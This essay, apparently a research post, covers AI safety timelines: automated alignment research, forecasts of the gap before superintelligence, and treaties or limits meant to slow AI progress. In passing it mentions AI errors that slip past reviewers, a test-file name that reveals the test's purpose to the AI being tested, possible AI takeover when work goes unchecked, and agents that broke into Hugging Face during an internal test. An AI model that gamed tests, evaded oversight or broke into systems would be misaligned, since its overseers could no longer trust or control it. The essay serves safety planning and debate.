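Bowkis and colleagues agree that human researchers make mistakes too, but they expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the AI being tested. Later results expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment an error might not come to light until a misaligned AI is already in use.

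OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do more and more of their safety work, according to Cotra in *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*. In that 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in October 2025, she discusses what could go wrong in the roughly twelve months after AI research becomes automated. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says Anthropic wants to use AI so that safety research keeps pace as AI begins to build itself. People slow the work down if they check everything the AIs produce, but they give the AIs the power to take over if they don't.

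Checking is part of the alignment work that AI can't speed up. If a person needs one hour to check work that would have taken them ten hours to produce, alignment research can go at most ten times faster, however fast the AI is. Better ways of checking could raise that limit, and researchers can develop them now.

### When does a twelve-month response have to start?

Li and colleagues' illustrative model of an explosion also gives a rule for how early to act, based on how fast AI is improving rather than on a calendar date. If each improvement is a doubling and *m* is the current expected doubling time, there is a 95% chance that the explosion is still at least 2.148*m* away. A response that takes twelve months and must be ready in time with 95% probability therefore has to start while

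m ≥ 12 / 2.148 ≈ 5.6 months.

The example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late to meet that standard. A twelve-month response launched at that point would have a 14% chance of not being ready in time. To meet the standard, it would have had to start one doubling earlier, when the expected doubling time was about 5.9 months. In practice, people would need to start even earlier, because superintelligence would arrive before software quality became infinite.

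Waiting for proof of an explosion would be much worse, because in this model the proof comes only when the explosion is probably 0.85 to 2.8 months away. A year-long response has to begin on weaker evidence, so it will sometimes turn out to have been unnecessary.

The 5.6 months isn't a threshold for governments to use, because nobody knows how strong the feedback is. The model is more useful for showing that the right time to start depends on the early part of the distribution rather than the average. The average time left in the model is 4.2 doubling times, nearly twice the 2.148 that the rule allows.

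### Planning for a short gap

The same is true of gap forecasts. The table shows how often a plan would run out of time, based on the lognormal curve for the Metaculus gap from weak AGI to superintelligence, which has a median of 28 months.

| Time the plan needs | Chance that the gap is shorter |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 13% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 33% |
| 24 months | 47% |

The median gap is long enough for all four plans to succeed, but the two-year plan still fails almost half the time. Lifland similarly forecasts a median gap of two years from AC to superintelligence, but with a 30% chance that it is under a year.

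Doubling every gap longer than 28 months would greatly raise the average gap without changing any figure in the table. Someone with a twelve-month plan needs to know how likely the gap is to be shorter than twelve months, and it makes no difference to them whether a slow takeoff lasts five years or fifty. Two forecasters with the same median can differ by a factor of several on that probability, so a published median alone isn't much use for planning.

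Overestimating the gap is harder to correct than underestimating it. People who prepare for a short gap waste some effort if it turns out to be long, but they can change their plans during it. If they prepare for a long gap and it turns out to be short, they may have no time to adjust. Short gaps also seem more likely when the first milestone comes early, and people will then have had less time to prepare before it.

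Extra effort during the gap is most valuable when the gap is nearly long enough for the plan, because saving a month or two could then decide whether the plan succeeds. If the gap lasts only two weeks, hardly any work done during it will matter, and only earlier preparation can help. Cutting the plan from twelve months to six would lower its chance of failure from 33% to 21%, as would adding six months to every gap.

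### Slowing down on purpose

In one ending of AI 2027, the leading company slows down after finding signs that its AI is misaligned. It is only a few months ahead of China, so it has little time to test its new approach, which luckily works. Lifland told AXRP that the AI Futures Project tried for a while to write a good ending in which solving alignment took more than two or three months, but had trouble finding geopolitical assumptions that would allow the extra time and still seem realistic.

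In AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The ten extra years would be enough to complete the five-year programme twice without help from AI. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, so those ten years don't belong in a forecast of the gap. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

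Plan A depends on an agreement with China. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that American officials in the story feel unable to slow down alone because Chinese research would continue. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes the plan as an arms control deal. Both countries could take the time they need to become confident in their systems, without worrying that the other was cutting corners to get ahead.

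*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter deal, also led by the United States and China. It would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's AI. Countries would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. If the deal took effect before AC arrived, it would mainly extend the period when people do the work themselves. That suits theory and institution-building, but researchers still couldn't test the more capable systems they worry about.

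Plan A allows some progress instead of stopping completely. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says this is mainly because treaties don't last forever. The START nuclear treaties collapsed after thirty years, and if an AI treaty did the same, the race would begin again, so it would be better to develop superintelligence carefully while the treaty was still in force. Stopping completely looks better to someone who expects a stable deal and thinks somewhat more capable AI wouldn't help much with alignment. A collapse could also leave companies with years of accumulated chips, unless the treaty limited those too, and the gap between milestones could then be shorter than if nobody had paused.

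Chan and colleagues suggest measures that don't require a ten-year plan. Governments could let companies continue automated research only if they monitor it properly, or could limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period. They could also prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres. Limiting each increase would set a minimum length for the gap. If superintelligence were four permitted increases away and companies had to wait six months after each of the first three, the gap would last at least a year and a half.

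Companies could also slow down by moving AI researchers from capability to alignment. In Li and colleagues' model, moving half of them makes the wait for an explosion about 2.6 times as long. That figure depends on Chan and colleagues' high value for the benefit of extra researchers. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace, the wait would be twice as long. If the share moved to other work rose to 47% when software was ten times better and 85% when it was a thousand times better, progress would be exponential and never explode. But Li and colleagues also give an example in which oversight keeps falling further behind, even though there is no explosion and nearly all the AI researchers end up working on something other than capability.

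### The price of delay

A slowdown would harm patients if AI would otherwise have brought new medical treatments sooner. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring some benefits forward by years or even decades. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that slowing progress would make the world worse for no reason while other problems, such as falling birth rates, continued.

Saying "for no reason" assumes that the extra time wouldn't reduce the risk, which is in dispute. But delay does do harm, and the harm grows with the length of the delay while the benefit may not. If the five-year programme needs 1.4 years and the gap would have lasted nine months, an extra eight months is very valuable. An extra ten years is much harder to justify unless people expect alignment to take far longer than planned, or want the time for something else, such as adapting institutions.

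Governments could also abuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system might let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Equal limits for all companies and outside inspections would make that harder to hide, though they wouldn't help much if the government controlled the inspectors. This is a strong reason to write the rules before the gap, when no one yet knows which company they would favour. Another reason is that measures to lengthen the gap take time to prepare, and AI would be improving faster than governments normally make policy.

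### Would slow adoption give people years anyway?

Some people think none of this will be necessary, because even very capable AI will take a long time to change the world. Chan and colleagues accept that this is possible. New technology needs experiments, specialised materials and often official approval, and better thinking doesn't remove those delays.

Slow adoption would give schools, employers and governments more time to adjust. It would help alignment work much less, because an AI can become superintelligent inside a company before many people outside have used it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Physical limits give alignment work more time only if they slow AI research itself, for example by making each training run take months.

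Slow physical work also delays defences. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at AI's speed. Slow physical work could therefore increase the danger in biology, even if it gives people more time in other areas.

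Another Astral Codex Ten reader asked what happens if progress is slower than expected. The reader recalled that people who see AI as a normal technology want very different preparations from those who expect superintelligence. Both groups could still support better tests for deception and outside inspection of AI companies, which would be useful whether the gap lasts nine months or thirty years. A ten-year halt to progress is a much bigger bet that one view of the gap is right, so it needs correspondingly stronger evidence.
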